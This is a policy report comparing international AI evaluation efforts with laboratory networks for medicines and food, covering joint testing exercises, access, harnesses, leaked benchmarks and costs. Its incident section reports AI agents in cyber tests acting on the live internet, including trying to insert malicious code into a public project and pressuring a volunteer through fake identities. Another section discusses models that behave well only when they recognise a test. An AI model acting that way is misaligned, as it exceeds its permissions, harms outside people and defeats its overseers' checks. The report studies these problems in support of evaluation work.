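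Model A, a large commercial model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B, a smaller downloadable model, averaged 23%. Pass rates were much higher in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, and reached about 99% in some categories. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Each model did each task once per language, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate near 50% by about eight percentage points in either direction. A model can also appear safer in a language because it is less capable in it. Model B protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, thinks this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The institute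 expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The UK led the work on cybersecurity. The UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two downloadable models, E and F, as agents on two sets of hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. Each agent had ten attempts at each puzzle. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the easier puzzles and Model F solved 56.5%, but neither solved much more than 10% of the harder ones.

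The three institutes then changed the settings one at a time. Doubling the amount of text the agents could read and write made almost no difference. Removing one of their tools made less difference than the institutes expected, because the agents found workarounds, such as running system commands from inside a Python program.

### Where the results diverged

The institutes did not always report the same result for the same test. Canada gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, Korea as 59.5% and France as 60%, which may be Korea's figure rounded. The gap is four or five tasks. Seah and colleagues do not explain it, but they mention that some scorers marked unclear cases as impossible to judge while others made themselves choose between pass and fail.

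The results differed more on tasks with hidden instructions. France found that Model A passed 92% of these tasks when they involved private information. Korea reported that neither model had successfully refused any such task in Korean. Language may explain part of the difference, but the institutes may also have counted different things. Under the common rules, an agent passes if it never notices the hidden instruction, even though it has not refused anything.

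The AI models used as judges disagreed with the human scorers much more than the institutes disagreed with each other. Model C differed from the human scorers in about 23% of cases on average, and Model D in about 28%, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, they disagreed with Kenya's scorers in 38% and 42% of cases. Poor results in these languages were to be expected from Model D, because its developer says it supports only English.

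The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. A public tester that relied on such a judge to save staff time would pass many agents that a person would fail.

Some errors affected everyone. The instructions for one hacking puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed for this reason. Like the Danish solvent case, this was a mistake in the written method. A keyword search also found signs of technical faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles another way, but the faults probably lowered their scores.

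The results published by the nine institutes are inconsistent about which model was affected by "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random as it is raised. In the detailed results, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings and the British summary reverse the two models. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it shows Model E's average score falling by 39% between the lowest and highest settings, so somebody probably swapped the letters in the key findings.

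The exercise was meant to find such problems, but it was not a proficiency test. In the work on fraud and leaks, the institutes mostly scored the output of a single set of runs. This shows whether they score alike, but not whether each would get the same result by running the test itself. In the cybersecurity work, three institutes did run the same basic test to check that their equipment was set up alike, but they then studied different settings.

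Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so a lack of money alone does not explain this, and both countries may have preferred other work. Still, an institute that only translates and scores has not shown that it could check a result by itself. Norway's medicines laboratory, though small, runs its own tests.

### From joint exercises to written guidance

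Since the third exercise, the Network has concentrated on agreeing how to test. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out and whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in normal use. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, look for faults in the results (for example by reading transcripts), and state how uncertain the results are. They should also report each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

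The members left five questions open:

1. Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the model could cause harm?
2. What should evaluators test first when they cannot test everything?
3. Which methods and results should they keep secret?
4. How flexible should a standard report template be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it?

The US institute, which hosted the San Diego meeting, was pleased with the outcome. Its parent agency, NIST, said that the emerging consensus reflected much of the institute's own work and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network (NIST, 2026).

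More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The Network's *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) covers existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice benchmarks. It recommends scoring every model by the same criteria, but allows evaluators to word the questions differently for each model to see the best it can do. It also recommends checking a representative sample of automatic scores against human judgement, which is sensible given the results in Telugu and Kiswahili.

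The guidance is much less specific than a pharmacopoeia, and it isn't binding. The heparin monograph specifies how to prepare the sample and which results fail, whereas the Network sets no pass or fail limits. The guidance also doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, which are among the tests that governments most need. The members plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

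### What EU law provides

The EU is the only member of the Network with a general legal power to demand access to the most capable models. Its AI Act treats these models separately from AI systems made for a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, are responsible for most AI systems. To help them, Article 84 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These structures are to test products when the authorities or the Commission ask, give independent technical advice, and develop new methods of analysis, as set out in Article 21(6) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. According to Recital 152, their purpose is to strengthen the member states' own capacity.

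The testing structure under Article 84 closely resembles an EU reference laboratory, but the article creates no national laboratories beneath it and requires no proficiency tests. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a structure yet. Member states had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The countries that were slowest to set up an authority would probably benefit most from a shared laboratory.

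Under the AI Act, if a national authority restricts a dangerous AI system that is also on sale elsewhere, it must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. Although they must then accept the authority's decision, nothing requires them to accept its test results before there is a problem, as they must with a vaccine certificate.

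The Commission has the power to evaluate general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to show that a model complies with the law, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can request access to the model through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

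These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little record of their use. They are also meant for investigations. The AI Office does not have to test each new model before release, and developers do not need a certificate to release one.

### Access by agreement in Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes have more experience with unreleased models, but they depend on the developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

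Access by agreement can be quick and quite deep, since a company that wants the institute's help may show it things that no law covers. But the company can also narrow the access, deliver the model late or end the arrangement. The Network's exercises avoided this problem by using mostly downloadable models, so its members did not practise testing the unreleased models that worry governments most.

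The US institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has worked with the company Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. It has tested about 30 models on them, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

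Hidden questions are a good defence against the kind of cheating that defeated the heparin test. But Meta, which develops competing models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A medicines laboratory part-owned by a drug manufacturer would have trouble showing that it was impartial.

In July 2026 NIST also opened a programme that lets developers submit models for testing on unseen data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists the programme's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. The unseen data resemble the blind samples that EDQM sends to laboratories, except that developers volunteer for the test.

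### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies are also inviting in private evaluators. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary and notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules and that the companies hold most of the power in the relationship.

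Some of these evaluators would be "embedded", meaning they would work inside a company and examine how it trains and protects its models. They could find risks that tests of the finished product would miss, as in the valsartan case.

Evaluators risk becoming too close to the company that gives them access. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed safeguards in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under the proposal, an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on the evaluator's findings. It should also have full control over what it writes. The proposal says companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

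These conditions would deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, though a company could still choose the evaluators it expects to be lenient. Vaccine batch release has the same weakness but limits it with common guidelines and outside audits.

State law fills part of the gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they have used outside evaluators and to report critical safety incidents to the state. As passed, it did not require an independent audit.

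The table compares all these arrangements with the laboratory networks. The AI testers have made the most progress on common methods but have barely started on audits and mutual recognition.

| | Legal access | Common methods | Peer audit | Mutual recognition | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines laboratories | Authorities can take or demand samples | Pharmacopoeia, licences and batch release guidelines | Yes, by other laboratories | Compulsory for EU batch release | Notices to other laboratories and authorities |
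| Food laboratories | Inspectors can take samples | EU rules, international standards and reference laboratories | Mainly accreditation and follow-up by reference laboratories | Shared accreditation rules, but businesses can dispute results | RASFF |
| International AI Network | None of its own | Voluntary guidance, not yet covering agents | No known system | No known system | No known system |
| EU under the AI Act | Commission can demand access to general-purpose models | Testing structures are to develop them | None under Article 84 | For some decisions, not for test results | Developers report serious incidents, and authorities notify each other of restrictions |
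| UK and US institutes | By agreement with developers | Their own, plus the Network's guidance | No known system | No known system | Depend on agreements |
| Embedded private evaluators | By the company's invitation | No uniform rules | No known system | No known system | Depend on what the company lets them publish |

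## Where AI systems differ from medicines and food as objects of testing

Public AI testers could copy the laboratories' audits, proficiency tests and recognition agreements. But some laboratory practices depend on features of medicines and food that AI models lack, so AI testers would need substitutes for those practices.

### A sample that can change

An inspector who takes tablets from a wholesaler can keep half of them for a second laboratory to test a year later. Outside testers usually cannot keep a copy of the most capable AI models, because these are mostly "hosted", meaning they run on computers the developer controls and customers reach them online. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes developers updating a model in the middle of an outside evaluation, which makes the earlier results useless, and overloaded providers switching to a weaker model without telling anyone.

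Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a company could also deliberately submit one version for testing and sell another that customers find more useful. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Without something like this, a Danish test result is of little use in Portugal, because nobody can show that the two countries are using the same model.

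An identifier helps only if somebody can check it. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a check that measures how surprising a service's answers would be if they came from the model it claims to sell. Each check takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 US cents in fees. Across 26 services that supplied the model they claimed, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When one answer in ten came from a different model, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of the 16 settings tried. However, the tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison. The trial used models that anyone can download, but a public laboratory would need the developer's help to check a closed one.

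Hosting the model also lets the developer see every test question. A manufacturer doesn't learn what a laboratory does with tablets from a wholesaler, but a developer can record a tester's prompts and may later train on them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt its memory so that even its operator cannot read it. Each party checks a signed record of the software before the developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions. The tester receives only the overall scores.

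They used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. With Singapore's institute, they also tested the model on private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The method seems practical, but it protects the questions only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so a public tester should probably insist on a different cloud provider.

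*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using similar hardware to publish results in a register and let users verify that they are using the model that was tested. This would be the closest substitute for keeping a half-pack of tablets in the cupboard.

Evaluators could instead go to the model, as inspectors go to a factory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as the developer's senior staff who do similar work, and a way to request more when they find something unexpected. It also suggests rotating them, or making them wait before they can join a company they have assessed, as regulators do in banking and nuclear power.

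### No approved limits

AI testers can share measurements much more easily than pass-or-fail judgments, because they may have no agreed limit to apply. When the Swiss laboratory measures 44.0 grams of protein in a product that must contain at least 45.0, the batch fails. By contrast, there is no agreed limit for deciding whether a model that correctly answers 67% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions has answered too many.

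Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why such limits are hard to set. Drug regulators know most of the ways a medicine can hurt people, and for harms such as liver damage they have decades of data and can estimate the likelihood. For the most advanced AI models, nobody has a complete list of the possible harms or knows how likely they are. The product is also hard to define, because further training or new surrounding software can change how dangerous a model is. A regulator therefore has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

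Institutes could instead use a limit to decide what to do next. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to settle before a test which decision it will inform and which results would change that decision. Several institutes could agree, for example, to run a longer cyber test whenever a model reaches a certain score on a quick one, without having to agree on what makes a model too dangerous to sell.

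Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA considers it impractical to test every input a medical device using generative AI might receive. The agency is exploring an assessment more like the one for doctors, with a broad examination of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. It would also grade the risk by what the device does and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. This approach suits a device with a defined job, but it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody can list all the jobs people will give it.

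### The harness is part of the result

An AI model needs software called a harness to take a test. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools and determines what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, used two harnesses to run the model on this set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

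With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published the scores on the same day:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
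| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter still beat the best Standard result by 34 percentage points. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. In July, OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

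According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports soon compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits it made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Medicines laboratories also get different results when they vary a method, as they did when they used different reaction times to test albumin for prekallikrein activator, an impurity. But a bottle of albumin contains the same amount of the impurity whichever method they use. A model has no score independent of the test harness, so a proficiency test for AI institutes could have an assigned value only if it fixed the harness, the settings and the computing budget.

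ARC Prize now plans to publish both results because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety tester usually needs the higher result, since customers and criminals will use the better software if they can get it. If a government required extra safeguards for any model that could do 80% of some dangerous task, a model with a gap like Astra's would score well below that limit with one harness and far above it with the other.

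The problem extends beyond one benchmark. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current methods of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes a field in which most results cannot be compared. Test methods written in as much detail as monographs would help, but testers would have to revise them whenever developers changed how their models store and use information.

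### Tests that leak and tests with mistakes

Publishing a pharmacopoeia test can help someone cheat, as the heparin case showed, but it does not improve an honest manufacturer's heparin. An AI model's score on a published test can rise without anyone intending it, because developers train models on much of the internet, and a model may learn the answers if the questions are there.

Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of such leakage for about half of 31 models, and another that found it inflates larger models' scores more. Some companies also choose which results to publish. One developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best.

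A set of questions therefore gets used up, like a reference standard, but testers cannot replace it with an identical one. New questions may be slightly easier or harder, so testers have to run the old and new sets side by side to keep results comparable.

Test questions stay useful for longer if they are kept secret. Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold material that could help attackers or end up in training data, according to UK AISI. But secrecy is difficult when the developer hosts the model being tested. Bucknall and colleagues note that ARC's organisers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully hidden questions because OpenAI would have been able to see them. If ten institutes share questions, the questions could also leak from any of the ten.

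Secret questions are also harder for outsiders to check, and even public ones contain mistakes. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI's audits found faults in SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks. If 8 of the 100 answers in an answer key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 92, and testers may conclude that it cannot solve the other 8.

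AI institutes could check their test questions before use, much as EDQM checks a reference standard. Two institutes could solve each question independently, and the question set could have a version number to show which results a later correction affects.

### Models that may notice the test

A tablet behaves the same in a laboratory as in a patient's home, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may encourage an advanced AI model to behave well in tests and differently in ordinary use. In their joint exercise on agents, the members of the international AI network also considered whether a model might detect that it was in a simulation. UK AISI gives this possibility as one reason to make tasks and tools realistic.

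If a model could recognise when it was being tested, any conclusion drawn from a sample of its behaviour would be weaker. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, 300 independent runs would have about a 95% chance of showing the problem at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved safely in those, only about 30 runs would be informative, the laboratory would not know which ones, and the chance would fall to about 26%.

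Food inspectors deal with a related problem by ordering from websites anonymously. An AI tester could use ordinary customer accounts, which would stop the company from giving it special treatment. The model might still detect that a task was artificial, so realistic tests need support from other evidence, such as incident reports from real use. Carpenter and Ezell also discuss studying a model's internals rather than relying only on its behavior, but in 2024 it was still unclear whether these methods would reveal much about large models.

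### When the sample acts outside the laboratory

Medicines laboratories already handle dangerous samples, including toxins and radioactive kits, but an AI system, unlike those samples, can look for ways to complete a task. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's tests of seven models on simulated computer networks in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

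In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents did not break out of their test environment, as the institute had given them internet access to download tools. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules. Agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

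Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this should not be read as a general rate because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, under conditions that ordinary users do not have. UK AISI also cannot say when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world. If the agent thought the people were part of the exercise, the problem would partly be that it mistook real life for a test, the reverse of recognizing a test.

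The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the 28th. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute is now restricting internet access in these tests, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that tasks can be solved as intended. It also plans an independent review with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

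ISO/IEC 17025 covers whether a laboratory's results are valid, but an AI institute could produce valid results while its agents disturbed people outside the test. Any peer audit of AI institutes should therefore also cover containment. Every institute with the most permissive access would need the same containment, which is an argument against giving that access to every country's institute. Containment may also make tests less accurate. An agent without internet access may be unable to show everything it can do, and an agent can more easily recognise a test if the network is obviously artificial.

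### What stays the same and what gets easier

The main reason for pooling still applies despite these differences, because the same few models are sold in many countries. The AI industry is also concentrated, which Carpenter and Ezell think may make regulation more feasible. A network has far fewer businesses to monitor than a food authority does if it covers only a handful of leading developers, although cheaper training could bring many smaller developers into the market.

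Testers can evaluate a model without knowing exactly how it works. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that researchers can establish whether a drug works without fully understanding how. The paper attributes the real difficulty to the way AI systems change over time and depend on their surroundings.

Some parts of testing are much easier with AI systems than with medicines and food. An institute can send a test to nine others in minutes, with no cold chain, customs forms or radioactive decay. Running the test does not use up the model, whereas testing a vaccine uses up the vial. The institute can also save every step an agent takes and have an institute in another country score the same record years later, whereas a laboratory cannot rerun a chemical reaction from its notes. If a model is downloadable, every unaltered copy is identical, so testers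 don't have to account for variation between batches.

However, a laboratory that has a copy of a test may still be unable to run it. Each of ARC Prize's Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, and staff have to translate tasks, repair environments and read the transcripts.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Public debate about the medicines analogy is mostly about approval before sale, and usually refers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute makes the historical case for such approval in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. In 1937, a badly prepared antibiotic killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries, because the company had not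 shown that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States.

Javorsky thinks approval also changed how companies compete, because a company that paid for careful tests was at a disadvantage until all of them had to test. She would put the same burden of proof on AI developers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, agrees, and calls drug-style approval "the very least we should have for AI" in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

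Javorsky concedes that the drug-approval model has drawbacks. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she blames part of this on regulators who have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. She also accepts that AI models that anyone can download would be almost impossible to regulate.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, while a delayed drug mainly affects the patients who need it. It adds that large companies can survive delays and pay for lawyers, but start-ups and university laboratories cannot. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, an AI analyst contrasts the ten years a drug takes to reach patients with the six months before a model is out of date. He would rather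 make developers liable for harm and require them to buy insurance.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that an approval body would punish companies the government dislikes. But in another article, it says that an FDA-type process has technical criteria, due process and some predictability, and that the White House's improvised approach lacks them.

The White House has gone back and forth on whether to regulate AI models like drugs. In May 2026, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that models should be released only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). In July, the departing AI adviser Sriram Krishnan promised that there would be no FDA for AI, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

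Others want to borrow only parts of the system. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, finds the FDA more useful as a source of lessons than as a model to copy. Because nobody can list all of AI's possible harms in advance, it suggests that financial regulation, which deals with system-wide risks, may be a closer match in that respect. Carpenter and Ezell take a similar position because they think the conditions for approval are largely missing now but could develop.

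Much of this dispute does not apply to the laboratory networks. Official laboratories delay sales only for batch release, usually by about a week. Objections about ten-year delays and the cost to start-ups are therefore weak arguments against public testing of models already on sale. The technical differences are a more serious obstacle, because a laboratory network could have the legal right to test every model and still be unable to say which version it had tested or what the score meant.

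## Whether a public network could match industry's AI testing capacity

Even with a stable model and an agreed harness, a public tester needs staff, computing power and sufficiently hard tests. The UK and US institutes have the most experience with unreleased models, but their resources differ greatly.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a two-year loan |
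| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total staff |
| Reports on individual models | Publishes them | Stopped publishing them in June 2026 |

The UK figures come from the institute itself, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times that of the US centre, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The estimates probably differ because only Transformer counts the loan.

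IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the US centre would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and at least $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. Britain is adding to its lead. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million, but doesn't state over how many years.

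The UK institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. The benefit is limited because hosted models run only on computers the developer controls.

### What a company's researchers can draw on

In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), use among the most active tenth reached about $23,000 a day.

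Over 250 working days, the median spending on agents comes to $600,000 per person. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at the US centre at about $350,000 a year, so the agents would cost more than the employee. A team of 140 people using agents at the median rate would spend $84 million a year on them, the entire budget IFP proposes.

The figures show how much computing an OpenAI researcher can put into a test without asking anyone outside the company. They cover research in general, so they don't isolate spending on evaluation, and list prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models.

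### What a test costs to run

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine sets of tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that repeating every test eight times would raise this to about $320,000. Repetition matters because an agent's results vary from run to run. In one customer-service test, the success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

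By 2022, a large test made up of written questions could already cost $10,926 per model. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Researchers found they could cut the written test to a hundredth of its size or less and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, however, the best comparable method reduces the work by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

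Longer tasks also need more computing, which is usually measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads or writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week.

A tester that sets the token limit too low will underestimate what a model can do. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The newest models gained most, so a poorly funded tester falls further behind with each generation even if its budget stays the same. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

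Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, quotes AISI's prices for one attempt at a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens:

| Model | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

At the Opus price, a billion tokens would cost about $850. If each attempt used a billion tokens, a test with eight attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks would cost 50 × 8 × $850 = $340,000 per model. IFP's budget reserves about 7% of the total for computing. The same share of the US centre's $15 million would be about $1 million, enough to run this one test on three models a year. Token prices may fall, but testers will also want to set longer tasks.

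### Running out of hard tasks

Funding for computing does not help if the tests are too easy. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

Within months, this was no longer enough. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder.

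The other 223 tasks could not make up for having only five hard ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, explains that the useful tasks are those a model solves about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, so those tasks reveal almost nothing about its limit. With only five hard tasks, a model that solves such tasks half the time has a 19% chance (6 ÷ 2⁵) of solving at least four by luck, which would make it look much better than it is.

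The calculations also became less stable. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity may force it to test models late or skip them.

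Long tasks are expensive to make because people have to attempt them first. Suppose a tester wants 50 tasks of 40 hours each and pays three experts to try every one. That takes 6,000 hours, more than three years of one person's work, and costs $600,000 at $100 an hour. Public testers would have to pay for a new set of tasks whenever models became too capable for the old one.

IFP is more optimistic and expects tests to last many years before they need major updates. This may be true of tests for hidden backdoors, but METR's experience makes it doubtful for tests of general ability. A $600,000 test adds $60,000 to the cost of testing each model if it lasts for ten models, and $300,000 if it lasts for two.

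### The arithmetic of pooling

Let F be the cost of setting up an evaluation and v the cost of running it on one model. If N authorities each do both, they pay:

**N(F + v)**

If one authority does the work and the others accept its result, they pay only once, plus the cost C of coordination and audit:

**F + v + C**

Pooling therefore saves (N − 1)(F + v) − C. It stops saving money when C reaches (N − 1)(F + v).

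The test with 50 long tasks has F = $600,000 and v = $340,000. Suppose ten authorities want the result and together hire two people to coordinate the work and check its quality. At IFP's price of $350,000 per person, C is $700,000.

| Arrangement | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All ten work alone | 10F + 10v | $9.40 million |
| One tests for everyone | F + v + C | $1.64 million |
| A second tester reruns the same test | F + 2v + C | $1.98 million |
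| A second tester builds and runs its own | 2F + 2v + C | $2.58 million |

Pooling saves $7.76 million here, and C would have to exceed $8.46 million to cancel the gain. A rerun by a second tester costs another $340,000. It can expose a wrong setting or a scoring error, but it will repeat any mistake in the tasks. A separate test costs $940,000 more than the single-tester arrangement but could catch a problem like the heparin contamination. For a decision such as whether to restrict a model, the separate test is well worth the extra money.

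For a cheap test, however, pooling can cost more than it saves. One run of GAIA, a ready-made test of general assistants, costs at most about $2,800. If ten authorities each run it, the nine unnecessary runs cost at most about $25,000 in total. One month of a coordinator's time costs about $29,000, so it would be cheaper for each authority to run GAIA itself and share the results by email.

The formula also overstates the savings if most authorities would not have tested at all. Suppose only two of the ten would have run the long test alone, at a total cost of $1.88 million. A pool with one tester would then save just $240,000, and a pool with two separate tests would cost $700,000 more than the two authorities would have spent alone. But either pool would give the other eight countries evidence they would not otherwise have had, which would be the main reason for most small countries to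 join.

### How governments could narrow the gap

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Ten days is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to investigate unexpected results. Developers could give public institutes earlier access by letting them start on a nearly finished version, much as in vaccine batch release, and then repeat a small part of the work on the final model. This would cost little, and governments should probably ask for it first.

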